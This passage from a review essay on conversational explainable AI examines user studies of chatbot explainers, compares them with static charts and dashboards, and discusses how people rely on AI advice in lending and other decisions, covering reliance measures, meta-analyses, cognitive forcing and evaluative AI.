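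### What practitioners ask for

Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, interviewed 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers who already used tools such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-four of the 26 brought up some form of interactive dialogue before the interviewers did. Many imagined questioning a model as they would question a colleague about a diagnosis. They agreed on several requirements:

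| Requirement | Number who agreed (of 26) |
|---|---|
| Users should not have to learn commands | 24 |
| The system should report how accurate its explanations are | 24 |
| It should remember the context and take follow-up questions | 23 |
| It should respond in real time | 21 |
| It should choose the explanation method | 17 |

These people clearly want dialogue, but they are not typical end users. They wrote code to produce explanations, so a system that took questions in plain language would save them work that Alex never had to do. They were also describing a hypothetical product, and 30-minute interviews cannot show whether it would have helped them understand their models. Almost as many complained about not knowing how accurate explanations are as about being unable to converse, so reporting accuracy deserves as much attention as dialogue, and a static explanation could do it too.

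Mathur and Desai argue that timing, tone and the history of a conversation affect how people understand an explanation, so researchers should stop testing explanations in isolation. They support this with imagined cases, not an experiment. In one, an app alerts Margaret, aged 72, that something in her health records needs a doctor's attention. When she asks why, it lists blood pressure averages and adherence scores. She is confused and says nothing at her next appointment. In another, a tutoring program gives a student called Kimi the same explanation of an algebra problem three times, though she keeps misreading which term to isolate first.

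Only Kimi's case clearly requires interaction. Kimi needs a system that detects that the explanation has failed and tries another, as Moore and Paris built theirs to do in 1992. Margaret might have done well with a single message in plain language.

### What interaction costs

The first drawback of interactive explanation is the time it takes. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding* (2025), Feustel, Schindler and colleagues had 80 people question an explainer about AI predictions of credit approval and diabetes. Their dialogues averaged between 10 and 14 turns. The explainer can also be slow, because LIME and SHAP have to run the model many times. An exact SHAP calculation considers every combination of features, which means 2⁶ = 64 combinations for Alex's six features but more than a billion for a model with 30. Practical versions use a sample of these combinations, and Lakkaraju and colleagues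 warn that asking the same question twice can then give different answers.

Many users also don't know what to ask. In an earlier version of Feustel's system, users could request background arguments about why a feature matters in lending or medicine, but they seldom did. When the new version offered these arguments, people accepted them in 76% of the dialogues where they were available. *Measures for explainable AI* lists ten questions that lead people to want an explanation, and designers can draw on these for other questions to suggest. A novice might not think to ask a machine some of them, such as what to do if it gets something wrong.

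However, suggestions influence what people ask. When the background arguments were available, people asked for a counterfactual in 36% of dialogues, down from 71%. An applicant who spends the conversation on why banks care about savings may never learn what would change the decision.

The most serious drawback is that a conversational explainer can give wrong answers in fluent sentences. TalkToModel's language model produced exactly the right commands for between 64% and 77% of test questions, depending on the dataset, and for between 24% and 51% of questions that combined commands in new ways. Yet Slack and colleagues report that in the user study it failed to handle only 6 of more than 1,000 messages. The study's questions were probably easier, and some inexact translations may still give the right answer. But because the grammar guarantees commands that will run, a mistranslated question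 can also produce a correct answer to a question the user didn't ask. Current language models would probably mistranslate fewer questions, but users would find the errors just as hard to notice.

Feustel and colleagues' sample dialogue contains such an error. When the user asks how the length of the loan affects the chance of approval, the system replies that lenders may look more favorably on large loans for home improvements. That is a sensible remark about lending, but it doesn't address the length of the loan or the model. Remarks like this would sound just as reasonable if the model had learned everything backwards. The researchers built such a model by training it on reversed answers. In the credit task, the 13 people who heard the background arguments agreed with this model's decisions more than the 27 who did not (4.15 against 3.30 out of 5). People chose whether to hear the arguments,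 so those who did may have been more trusting to begin with.

Designers can make such errors easier to spot. TalkToModel's template-based replies include the selection used, such as patients over 30, so a user who had asked about patients under 30 could see the mistake. A language model that rewrites the reply might drop that phrase because it sounds clumsy. Designers could therefore display the system's interpretation of the question and the figures the explanation method returned next to every reply, and clearly label any reply produced without running a method.

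## Whether dialogue improves understanding

An explainer can answer every question correctly and still teach people no more than a good leaflet. Few studies have compared interactive explanations with fixed ones, and in several of them the people given interactive explanations also received more information.

### Sliders without conversation

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, tested interaction without dialogue. Their algorithm sorted imaginary applicants to a master's programme into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept, by adding up weighted scores for 15 attributes such as test results. They randomly assigned 199 people to one of five web pages. The control page only listed the attributes. Two static pages showed a fixed set of applicants and the decision on each. Two interactive pages let people change an applicant's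 attributes and see the effect on the decision. One static page and one interactive page also had a chart of how the attributes added up.

The quiz had 12 questions. In some, people predicted how the algorithm would classify an applicant, and in others they chose which of several changes would help an applicant most. In three, they predicted what would happen if an attribute with a hidden name increased. Hiding the name stopped them from relying on general knowledge, since almost anyone would guess that better grades help.

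| Page | Correct answers (out of 12) | Minutes spent | Self-rated understanding (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Static | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Static, with chart | 6.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Interactive | 6.9 | 10.0 | 5.3 |
| Interactive, with chart | 7.5 | 11.9 | 5.4 |

Cheng and colleagues report that people given interactive explanations answered about two more questions correctly than people given static ones. Based on the group averages, the difference was about 1.8 without the chart and 1.5 with it. The reported figure of two seems to come from counting the control group among the static ones. People with sliders also took over four minutes longer, and none of the pages changed how much people trusted the algorithm.

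Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) object in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* that the study did not measure what people could have guessed before they saw an explanation. Random assignment largely answers this, because it should spread good guessers evenly across the groups. A bigger problem is that people seem to have had the interfaces open during the quiz, since Cheng and colleagues describe the recorded time as time spent using them to answer the questions. Someone with sliders could then try out a change and read off the result, so part of the gain may reflect what people could look up rather than what they had learned.

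### Questions to a hidden expert

*May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023) tested free conversation with a human expert, using 120 participants from disciplines as varied as sociology and engineering. Those who talked with the expert believed they were chatting with an AI system.

The test used three image classifiers of different accuracy. In each of five questions, all three gave a picture the same label, such as "Siamese cat". Highlighting showed participants which parts of the picture had influenced each classifier, and they chose the classifier they expected to be most accurate on new pictures. The better choice was a classifier that relied on several distinctive features, such as the cat's head and body, and ignored the background. Zhang, Yang and Li picked pictures for which this rule gave the right answer. They produced the highlighting with LIME for half the participants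 and with another method, Grad-CAM, for the rest.

After the first test, half the participants chatted with the expert about a different picture. The others spent 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation, reading the same explanation on their own. Then everyone answered the five questions again.

| Highlighting | Group | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Conversation | 38% | 53% |
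| LIME | Reading | 37% | 40% |
| Grad-CAM | Conversation | 82% | 92% |
| Grad-CAM | Reading | 81% | 79% |

With either explanation method, conversation raised scores by about 12 percentage points more than reading did, or a little over half a question out of five. After talking to the expert, people also rated their understanding about 1.3 points higher on a seven-point scale. Those ratings are a poor guide to performance. Before the conversations, people who saw Grad-CAM answered more than twice as many questions correctly as people who saw LIME, but the two groups rated their understanding about the same.

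The readers had only the page in front of them, while participants who talked to the expert could learn things that were not on it. Many asked about basics, such as what a deep learning model is, or about how the highlighting worked. The conversations averaged 27.4 turns of about 14 words each, or less than 400 words in total. A page of answers to common questions could hold as much, but no group in the study read one. The experiment therefore shows that people needed more information than the explanation gave them, but not whether they needed a conversation to get it.

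### A machine in the expert's place

Two years later, in *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the expert with a chatbot, EMCEE. They started from LLaVA-1.5, an openly available model that handles text and images, and had it write 2,000 practice conversations about explanation methods. A separate program removed answers it classified as false, and the researchers retrained the model on what was left. They ran this cycle five times.

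Sixty people took the same kind of test in three groups of 20. One group talked to EMCEE, another talked to the original LLaVA-1.5, and the third read for 15 minutes. Each person answered five questions before and five after, so each group gave 100 answers each time.

| Group | Additional correct answers (out of 100) | Rise in self-rated understanding (1–7) | Chatbot replies that raters judged correct |
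|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 2 | −0.05 | – |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 8 | 0.80 | 72% |
| EMCEE | 21 | 1.30 | 83% |

EMCEE's users improved by 16 and 12 points with the two highlighting methods that both experiments used, compared with 15 and 10 for people who had talked to the human expert. This suggests that a machine can do the expert's job, though only five people used EMCEE with each method, so a single answer changed the score by four points.

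The LLaVA-1.5 group is better evidence on the value of dialogue. Its members had the same chat window but gained only six more correct answers per hundred than the readers, though they felt that they understood considerably more. Chatting with a model with little knowledge of the subject apparently increases people's sense of understanding much more than their actual understanding. Current models are far stronger than LLaVA-1.5 and could probably explain these methods correctly without retraining. But raters judged about one in six of the sampled EMCEE replies to be wrong, and its users had no obvious way of telling which.

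### The same information in two forms

To isolate the effect of dialogue, researchers have to give every group the same information. Mindlin and colleagues did this with 200 lay people who were learning how a model predicted income. Everyone first guessed the model's output for several people's records. Then one group clicked on questions from a menu and saw each answer appear in a chat window, while the other got all the answers at once in a written report, with the questions in the same order. Finally, everyone predicted the model's output for the original records again, without help. The menu group understood the model significantly better (p < 0.004).

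This is the best evidence that steering helps even when it brings no new information. It also supports the premise that unnecessary information does harm, because the report's readers had to find what they needed among everything else. But participants did not type questions, and the system did not try to work out what they believed. A web page with headings that expand when clicked would offer nearly the same thing.

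*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared a real chatbot with fixed text and found no difference. The 42 participants learned to forecast bicycle rentals with help from a deliberately undertrained model, which made mistakes such as predicting more rentals in high winds. Everyone saw charts of how each feature affected the forecast. One group could also question an assistant built on an OpenAI language model, and the other could open a written list of questions and answers. The researchers then took the help away and tested what people remembered.

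| Test | Chatbot | Written answers | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the model behaves | 50% | 47% | 20% |
| Where the model makes large errors | 34% | 31% | 17% |

Neither difference was close to significant. Kruschel and colleagues would not expect a much larger sample to change this, but their data can't support so firm a claim, because the results for the questions about how the model behaves are compatible with anything from a chatbot advantage of roughly 15 points to a disadvantage of about 9. Participants also used the help only modestly, so many had hardly received the treatment.

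Still, the written answers were a stronger baseline than most chatbots have been compared with. The researchers had based them on common questions from earlier trials and on the topics the chatbot was meant to cover. Zhang, Yang and Li's readers had no such answers. Questions that come up repeatedly can be answered in advance. A separate experiment on loan decisions, *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, even found that participants understood the features less well with an explainer built on a language model.

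### Misreadings that survive a correct answer

In all these studies, people either asked about what puzzled them or were given answers to common questions. By contrast, the nine people whom Xuan and colleagues interviewed about Alex's credit score had unknowingly drawn conclusions that their charts could not support. The researchers then used the interviews to test whether more information would correct these misunderstandings.

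The researchers first put all three explanations on one dashboard, which now had the information to answer every question. People tended to stay with the chart they liked best. One participant had ranked the features by their ICE curves, then noticed that the feature importance chart gave a similar ranking. The participant took this as proof that ICE curves show importance, although the two rankings agreed only by chance. Another participant couldn't understand the feature importance chart and kept using the ICE curves for everything.

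Next, each participant chose one explanation and discussed it with an ordinary conversational explainer, which matched each question to a suitable explanation and displayed it. People found the information more easily, but their misreadings often remained. One was confused that the most important features across all applicants differed from those for Alex. Another read the feature importance chart and still believed that the features in the counterfactual must be the important ones. A third asked why ICE curves couldn't be used for ranking, since they showed where Alex stood and what would happen after a change.

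The explainer had answered these people's questions without telling them why their earlier reasoning was wrong, so they had no reason to give it up. However, the interviews were a hard test, because participants had already defended their answers aloud to an interviewer twice, and people may be slower to abandon a belief they have just argued for.

### A system that checks the question against the chart

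Xuan and colleagues responded with a new explainer, Explanation Navigator. It keeps a short entry on each type of explanation, covering its purpose, how the software produces it and which conclusions it doesn't support. If Alex is looking at the ICE curves and asks which feature mattered most, the system takes four steps.

1. It identifies what Alex wants to know, which is a ranking of the features.
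2. It compares this with the entry for ICE curves and finds that they can't provide one.
3. It tells Alex why. Each curve shows how the score would respond if one feature changed and the others stayed the same, which is not how much the present value contributed to the score of 31.
4. It shows the feature importance chart and explains why that chart does answer the question.

The ICE curves stay on the screen throughout, so Alex can compare the two. If the answer can be read from the chart on display, the system simply gives it. A language model, GPT-5.1, interprets the questions and words the replies, while ordinary software calculates the charts. In a sample of 100 questions from the experiment, GPT-5.1 selected an appropriate tool 83 times.

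The method resembles a refutation text, except that the system has to infer the false belief from the user's question. A user who asks for a ranking while looking at ICE curves may think the curves show one or may just want a ranking, and the reply suits both cases.

To test the system, the researchers gave 316 people either a feature importance chart or ICE curves. Some had only the chart and a brief note on what it showed. Others could also question a reduced version of the system that stopped after step 3, so it stated the limit without supplying another chart. The rest had the full system. Everyone studied two sample applicants, and people with either version of the system had to ask at least five questions about each.

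The chatbot then disappeared, and everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants. The chart on display had enough information to answer four of the questions. For the other six, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Questions | Chart only | Limit stated | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance, answerable | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Feature importance, unanswerable | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
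| ICE curves, unanswerable | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

On the answerable questions about ICE curves, people who had used the full system scored 13.4 points higher than people with only the chart.

16.4% is lower than guessing would produce, because most questions had only three or four options. The ICE curves were leading people to wrong answers. Stating the limit roughly doubled the share of unanswerable questions about these curves that people answered correctly, and the full system raised it further. But people who had used the full system still got more than a third of the unanswerable questions wrong.

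Participants improved on the answerable questions, so they had not merely learned to choose "cannot tell" whenever they were unsure. That habit would have made them do worse on those questions.

People with the full system did not find the explanations significantly easier to understand than the other groups did, so a researcher who had asked only about ease of understanding would have missed the whole effect. When the system stated the limits of the feature importance chart without offering another chart, people rated it as less detailed than did people who were not told its limits. A bank that discloses a chart's limits may therefore leave customers less satisfied unless it also supplies the missing information.

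### What else could explain the gain

The system taught people the distinction that the quiz tested. According to its entry for ICE curves, they can't rank the features by importance, which is the right answer to one type of quiz question. The chatbot groups also received instructions to find out what the chart could and could not show, along with suggested questions. One of these was whether the explanation held for other applicants, which the quiz also covered. Only the chatbot groups got to practise, although everyone knew that the quiz would test whether the chart gave enough information.

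Teaching a distinction and then testing it is reasonable if the distinction matters, as it does for Alex. The quiz also used new applicants, so participants could not simply repeat what they had heard about the old ones. But they saw the same type of chart in both phases. The results don't show whether someone who has learned the limits of ICE curves would be more careful with a counterfactual, or better at predicting the bank's decisions.

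The chatbot groups may also have done better partly because they spent longer with the charts. They took about 16 minutes to finish the study, compared with an average of 10.1 for people with only the chart. But time can't easily explain the difference between the two chatbot groups, which had the same instructions, asked a similar number of questions (11.4 and 12.1 on average), and talked to the system for 6.4 and 7.4 minutes. The full system's lead of 16 points for feature importance and 26 for ICE curves is therefore the most secure result in the experiment. It shows that people recognise a chart's limits better when they also see a chart that can do what the first one can't.

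Participants took the quiz right after the practice, so it is unknown whether they retained what they learned. The researchers also did not test them beforehand. In the interviews, the researchers watched people misread a chart and then tried to correct them, but in the experiment the chatbot was available from the start. It may have prevented many misreadings that would have been harder to correct once people had made them.

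The full system supplements a chart with a statement of the chart's limits and a second chart that answers the question. The experiment tested the original chart with neither addition, with the statement alone, and with both. Its most important gap is that it did not test adding the second chart alone, which is what an ordinary conversational explainer supplies. Xuan and colleagues left this condition out because the ordinary explainer had failed in the interviews. Nine interviews can show that such an explainer sometimes fails to correct people, but not how its users would have scored on this quiz. Without that score, it is impossible to tell how much of the full system's success came from pointing out the error.

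### Whether the talk has to find the error

An ordinary chatbot can prevent some misreadings even if it isn't designed to detect them. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026), five people with healthcare backgrounds used a chatbot and a dashboard to examine the same heart disease model, with the same explanation methods behind both. When asked which feature had contributed most to one patient's prediction, four of the five named the right feature using the chatbot. Using the dashboard for a different patient, all five named the feature that mattered most across all patients. The dashboard displayed both rankings side by side, and two people said they couldn't tell which one the question referred to. The chatbot's reply covered only the patient in question, so this confusion was unlikely.

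The chatbot also led one participant to think that the language model running the chat had made the predictions, which actually came from a decision tree. Barbu and colleagues had to exclude half of the ten people they recruited, so their results are more illustrations than measurements. This mistake could still matter a great deal, because a doctor who thinks a chatbot is diagnosing the patient has a poor basis for judging when the diagnosis is likely to be wrong.

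The quality of the conversation matters too. *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced TalkToModel's conversation component with a language model that calls tools, and kept the underlying explanations the same. In a study with 30 people, users of the new version completed their tasks more accurately and in fewer turns. Both versions were chatbots, so the study doesn't show that conversation works better than a static explanation. But disappointing results with a clumsy chatbot may not predict how well a better one would work.

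Conversation can therefore help without diagnosing what people misunderstand, because it lets them ask for what they are missing and skip what they don't need. Neither benefit is unique to conversation. Mindlin and colleagues obtained their result with a menu, and Kruschel and colleagues found no clear difference between a chatbot and a well-prepared list of answers. When people haven't noticed their mistake, answering their next question correctly is often not enough. The best available evidence favours telling them why their inference fails and then giving them an explanation that supports the right one.

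That correction doesn't have to come in a conversation either. All nine people interviewed ranked the features by their ICE curves, so the bank could print a warning against this under the curves and place the feature importance chart next to it. Xuan and colleagues argue that listing every limit of a chart would overload its readers, which is plausible, but a note on the one or two most common errors would be short. They did not compare their system with such a note. A conversation should have the clearest advantage where people make too many different mistakes for a short note to cover.

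Even then, dialogue works only if people say something that reveals their mistake. Participants in the experiment had to ask at least ten questions, and on average asked only one or two more. Kruschel and colleagues set no such minimum, and their participants made little use of the chatbot. Alex, who feels sure that another loan would help, might never open the chat window unless the explainer asked a question first.

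## Whether dialogue improves decisions

Xuan and colleagues' Explanation Navigator made people better at recognising what a chart can show, but nobody in the experiment had to decide whether to lend. A loan officer can understand an explanation without making a better decision. Suppose the bank's system gives a self-employed applicant a low score, and the feature importance chart correctly shows that the applicant's large number of loans lowered it most. The officer now knows why the score is low, but the chart doesn't show whether the applicant will repay. It will improve her decision only if she can combine it with something else she knows, such as that self-employed people often borrow to buy equipment and pay the money back.

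*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) evaluates an explanation by how much it improves the decisions people make with it. Explanations that do well on tests of understanding can do badly by this standard.

### Two measures of reliance

The simplest way to measure an AI's influence is to count how often people follow its advice. Kühl and colleagues found that people complied more with an AI's estimates of strangers' ages when they saw explanations. But compliance helps only when the advice is right. People who agree with an AI may also have made the same decision without it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) points out that researchers therefore need to know how people perform before they see the advice.

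Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore use cases in which the person's first decision differs from the AI's:

relative AI reliance = (times the person switches to the AI's answer) ÷ (cases in which the AI is right and the person is at first wrong)

relative self-reliance = (times the person keeps their own answer) ÷ (cases in which the AI is wrong and the person is at first right)

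Suppose an officer judges 100 applicants, sees the system's advice on each, and decides again. Later it becomes clear who was creditworthy.

| First decisions | Cases | Right after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Officer and system both right | 60 | 60 |
| Officer and system both wrong | 10 | 0 |
| System right, officer wrong | 18 | 12 |
| Officer right, system wrong | 12 | 6 |

Her relative AI reliance is 12 ÷ 18 ≈ 0.67 and her relative self-reliance is 6 ÷ 12 = 0.5. She would have made 72 correct decisions alone and makes 78 with the advice. But the system alone would also have made 78, so the bank gains no accuracy from having her check its advice.

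Now suppose an explanation makes her more inclined to follow the system. She switches to its answer in 15 of the 18 cases where it is right, but keeps her own in only 3 of the 12 where it is wrong. Her total is 60 + 15 + 3 = 78 again, so the explanation has changed how she decides but not how often she is right. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, which here would require at least 79 correct decisions.

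### Ten loan decisions

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) used both measures to test dialogue in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* They asked 306 people to judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. People first decided alone, then saw an AI's verdict and decided again. One group saw only the verdict. The other four could also explore the same five kinds of explanation, including SHAP contributions, counterfactuals and a tool for changing the applicant's details:

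- The dashboard group picked explanations from a row of tabs.
- One group had a scripted conversation, in which a chatbot offered questions as buttons.
- Another had a scripted conversation that also drew attention to the three features they had given as reasons for their first decision, and compared these with the model's.
- The last group typed questions to an agent built on GPT-4, which ran the explanation methods and put the results into words.

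| Group | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Accuracy | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 0.35 | 0.57 | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 0.50 | 0.29 | 65% | 34 |
| Scripted conversation | 0.60 | 0.23 | 67% | 52 |
| Scripted, with the user's reasons | 0.52 | 0.26 | 64% | 45 |
| Language-model agent | 0.48 | 0.11 | 63% | 62 |

All four groups with explanations kept a correct answer significantly less often than the group without them. People who used the language-model agent gave up a correct answer in nearly nine out of ten cases, significantly more often than dashboard users did. The scripted conversations did not differ significantly from the dashboard on either measure.

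The evidence that explanations helped people accept good advice is weaker. Only the scripted conversation led to significantly higher AI reliance than the verdict alone. The overall test across groups (p = 0.026) also did not meet the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that He and colleagues set because they were testing four hypotheses.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. It averaged 64.5%, while the AI judged 70% of the applicants correctly, so people would have done better to accept every verdict. The explanations made them defer to the AI more often but not much better at judging when to do so. Still, people given the scripted conversation were five percentage points more accurate than those shown only the verdict, which is not a trivial difference. The overall test for accuracy narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059), so a larger study might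 find a real gain.

He and colleagues write in their abstract that conversation led to a better understanding of the AI than the dashboard did, but their tests don't support this. Self-rated understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the scripted conversations, and the language-model group did significantly worse than all three of those groups on the objective measure of feature understanding. The abstract also reports higher trust with conversation. People with a dashboard or a scripted conversation rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than people with only the verdict did, but conversation had no significant advantage over the dashboard.

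The study's design limits how far these results apply. The AI was wrong about only three applicants, so each person's self-reliance is measured on at most three cases. He and colleagues chose two of those three because the model was highly confident in its mistake, and explanations of confident mistakes may look much like explanations of confident right answers. They added the language-model group in a follow-up that they had not preregistered, so random assignment does not guarantee that its members resembled the other participants. A newer model than GPT-4 would probably describe the explanations more accurately, but it might also be more convincing when the AI's verdict is wrong.

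Because the dashboard was also interactive and no group received a fixed explanation, the study can't show whether people decide better when they can steer the explanation. People took 11 to 18 minutes longer when the same explanations came through a scripted conversation instead of the dashboard, and they did not make significantly better decisions. This result counts against step 6 of the argument for interactive explanation, at least where "interactive" means conversational.

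### Why people gave way

He and colleagues suspect that exploring the explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, which led them to trust the AI when they shouldn't have. The evidence is correlational. People who felt more strongly that the explanations had improved their understanding of the features less often kept their own answers when those were right (a correlation of −0.29). This feeling was hardly related to their accuracy (0.05).

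This is consistent with an illusion of understanding but doesn't establish one, because He and colleagues did not have people rate their understanding before and after a test, as Chromik and colleagues had done. People who scored higher on the objective measure of feature understanding also held firm against the model's mistakes less often (−0.30). If false confidence were the whole problem, people who understood the model should have resisted those mistakes better.

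The objective measure may partly reflect agreement with the AI. It applied nDCG to the three features that people said had most influenced their own decisions, not to those they thought had influenced the model. Someone who adopts the AI's verdict may adopt its reasons too. How often people agreed with the AI correlated more strongly with this score (0.47) than with any rating of understanding, trust or the explanations' usefulness.

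A simpler possibility is that people were given only one side of the argument. The five methods showed how the model had reached its verdict or what would change it, but none was designed to provide arguments against it. Users of the language-model agent sent about three messages per applicant, some asking for the agent's own opinion on whether the applicant was creditworthy. If the agent repeated the model's verdict, users may have taken this as independent confirmation.

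*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) partly supports this account. It varied how persuasively a language model explained an AI's predictions. People relied more on the predictions when they saw the explanations, and reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Average accuracy did not improve, and people took longer to respond. To distinguish persuasion from an illusion of understanding, researchers could give some participants an equally detailed case against the AI's verdict. If those participants stick to their own judgment more often, ordinary explanations probably do much of their harm by being one-sided.

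### What many experiments show together

He and colleagues' result is not unusual for explanations in general. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, combined results from nine articles. To compare different tasks, they divided each difference in accuracy by the spread of people's scores:

standardised mean difference = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy with the AI's advice alone) ÷ standard deviation of accuracy

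Adding explanations to AI advice had no clear effect on performance, with a pooled difference of 0.07 (95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30). People with both advice and explanations did much better than people with no AI (a difference of 0.59), so most of that benefit seems to come from the advice.

Haag (2026) made the same comparison in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, with three times as many articles and 7,706 participants. The pooled difference was statistically significant, at 0.09 standard deviations. In He and colleagues' study, individual accuracy had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so an effect of that size would mean about one more correct decision in a hundred.

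Even this figure may be too high. The difference was 0.05 and not significant in studies with a low risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with a high risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Haag compared feature importance, counterfactuals and examples, but did not compare explanations that users could question with ones they couldn't. The analysis also left out studies in which people saw explanations only after finishing a task, so it provides little evidence about what officers might learn from explanations over months of work.

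A broader meta-analysis suggests that it matters more how good people are at the task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, examined 106 experiments and found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI did together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better. When people were better than the AI on their own, though, the combination tended to beat both. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

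| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. The loan study fits this pattern: people in a pilot without advice were right about 60% of the time, less often than the AI they had to check, and people working with the AI were more accurate than people alone but less accurate than the AI alone. An experienced loan officer might do better with the same explanations.

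All these experiments predate the spread of capable chatbots or deal mostly with other kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. The general pattern was the same, but experiments in which the AI gave an explanation now showed larger improvements over people working alone (p = 0.002). This is encouraging, but the analysis compares separate experiments, which may also differ in their tasks or participants. It also measures improvement over working without AI, so it doesn't separate the value of the explanation from that of the advice.

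### Explanations that people can check

Explanations can help a great deal on some tasks even if their average effect is near zero. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that a person and an AI together rarely outperform either one alone, even with explanations, because the explanations rarely let the person verify the AI's advice. Someone who can't solve a crossword clue can often confirm a suggested answer once they see how the wordplay works, but a loan officer can't confirm a recommendation this way from a chart of SHAP contributions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

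*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) shows that the benefit can be large. People answered questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools, with help from an AI that was often wrong.

| Help | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
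| With a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These figures imply that the AI was right 60% of the time, so people who read the language model's explanations did better than the AI. Unlike He and colleagues' participants, they improved both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, probably because the question contains everything needed to check an argument about it, whereas nothing in a loan application shows whether the applicant will repay. The reported statistics suggest that there were only about 80 participants in four groups, but the 24-point gap is large enough to take seriously.

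Other recent results are less dramatic. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, or two to four percentage points. But the explanations did not measurably differ in how they affected people's willingness to follow right and wrong advice, so there is little sign that they helped people tell the two apart.

People may also miss useful information that an explanation could point them to. *Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalysed two experiments, on spotting deceptive texts and judging whether reviews were positive. It estimated that the best possible use of the explanations and the texts could improve accuracy by roughly 10% and 15%, respectively, over the AI's prediction alone. Dialogue might help people achieve some of this improvement by letting them ask for the evidence they need. In *Interactive XAI and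 Appropriate Reliance*, Lomo and Singh (2025) predict that dialogue will help people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. They propose to test this by comparing dialogue with fixed charts in a deception-detection task. An earlier experiment by He and colleagues did not support their similar prediction.

### Making people think first

If people accept advice because checking it is tiring, a better explanation may not help unless something makes them check. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick acceptance. These may delay the advice or require people to commit to an answer before seeing it. The researchers recruited 200 people online, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM.

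Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least. A bank that chose its interface by officers' satisfaction ratings might therefore reject the version that prevented the most mistakes. The benefit was also greater for people with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking, so forcing might do little for the officers who most needed help.

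Later evidence is mixed. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which left people to complete the reasoning themselves. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions. However, *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three cognitive forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's biasing influence, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. Paths and spellings are much easier to check than the risk that a patient will become violent, so forcing may work best where people can find the right answer once they try.

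Participants in He and colleagues' study in effect used one of these designs, because they all committed to a decision before seeing the AI's. Those with explanations still gave up most of their correct answers when the AI disagreed. The study had no group that saw the advice immediately, so it cannot show whether committing first helped. The two reliance measures also require a first decision, so measuring an officer's reliance means making her think before she sees the score. She may not normally do this, which limits what the measures can show about ordinary work.

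A conversational explainer could do some of the forcing by asking users questions as well as answering theirs. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that questions designed to make people reason about a language model's answer can help them recognise flawed claims. It also cites a finding that explanations and sources can make people less willing to ask follow-up questions. An explainer that waits for users to object may therefore be least likely to get an objection just after giving a plausible explanation.

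### Evidence instead of a verdict

Miller proposes a larger change, which he calls evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The user suggests a hypothesis, and the system supplies evidence for and against it but need not recommend anything. A loan officer who thinks an applicant will repay could ask for the evidence for and against that view, then do the same for the opposite view. She has no recommendation to defer to, and she decides which possibilities to examine.

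Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that uses a statistic called the weight of evidence. In its usual form, for a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e,

weight = log(probability of e if h is true ÷ probability of e if h is false)

Suppose 10% of borrowers who repay have a recent late payment, compared with 30% of those who don't. A recent late payment then has a weight of ln(0.1 ÷ 0.3) ≈ −1.1 for the hypothesis that an applicant will repay. The minus sign means it counts against the hypothesis. A fact equally common in both groups has a weight of 0.

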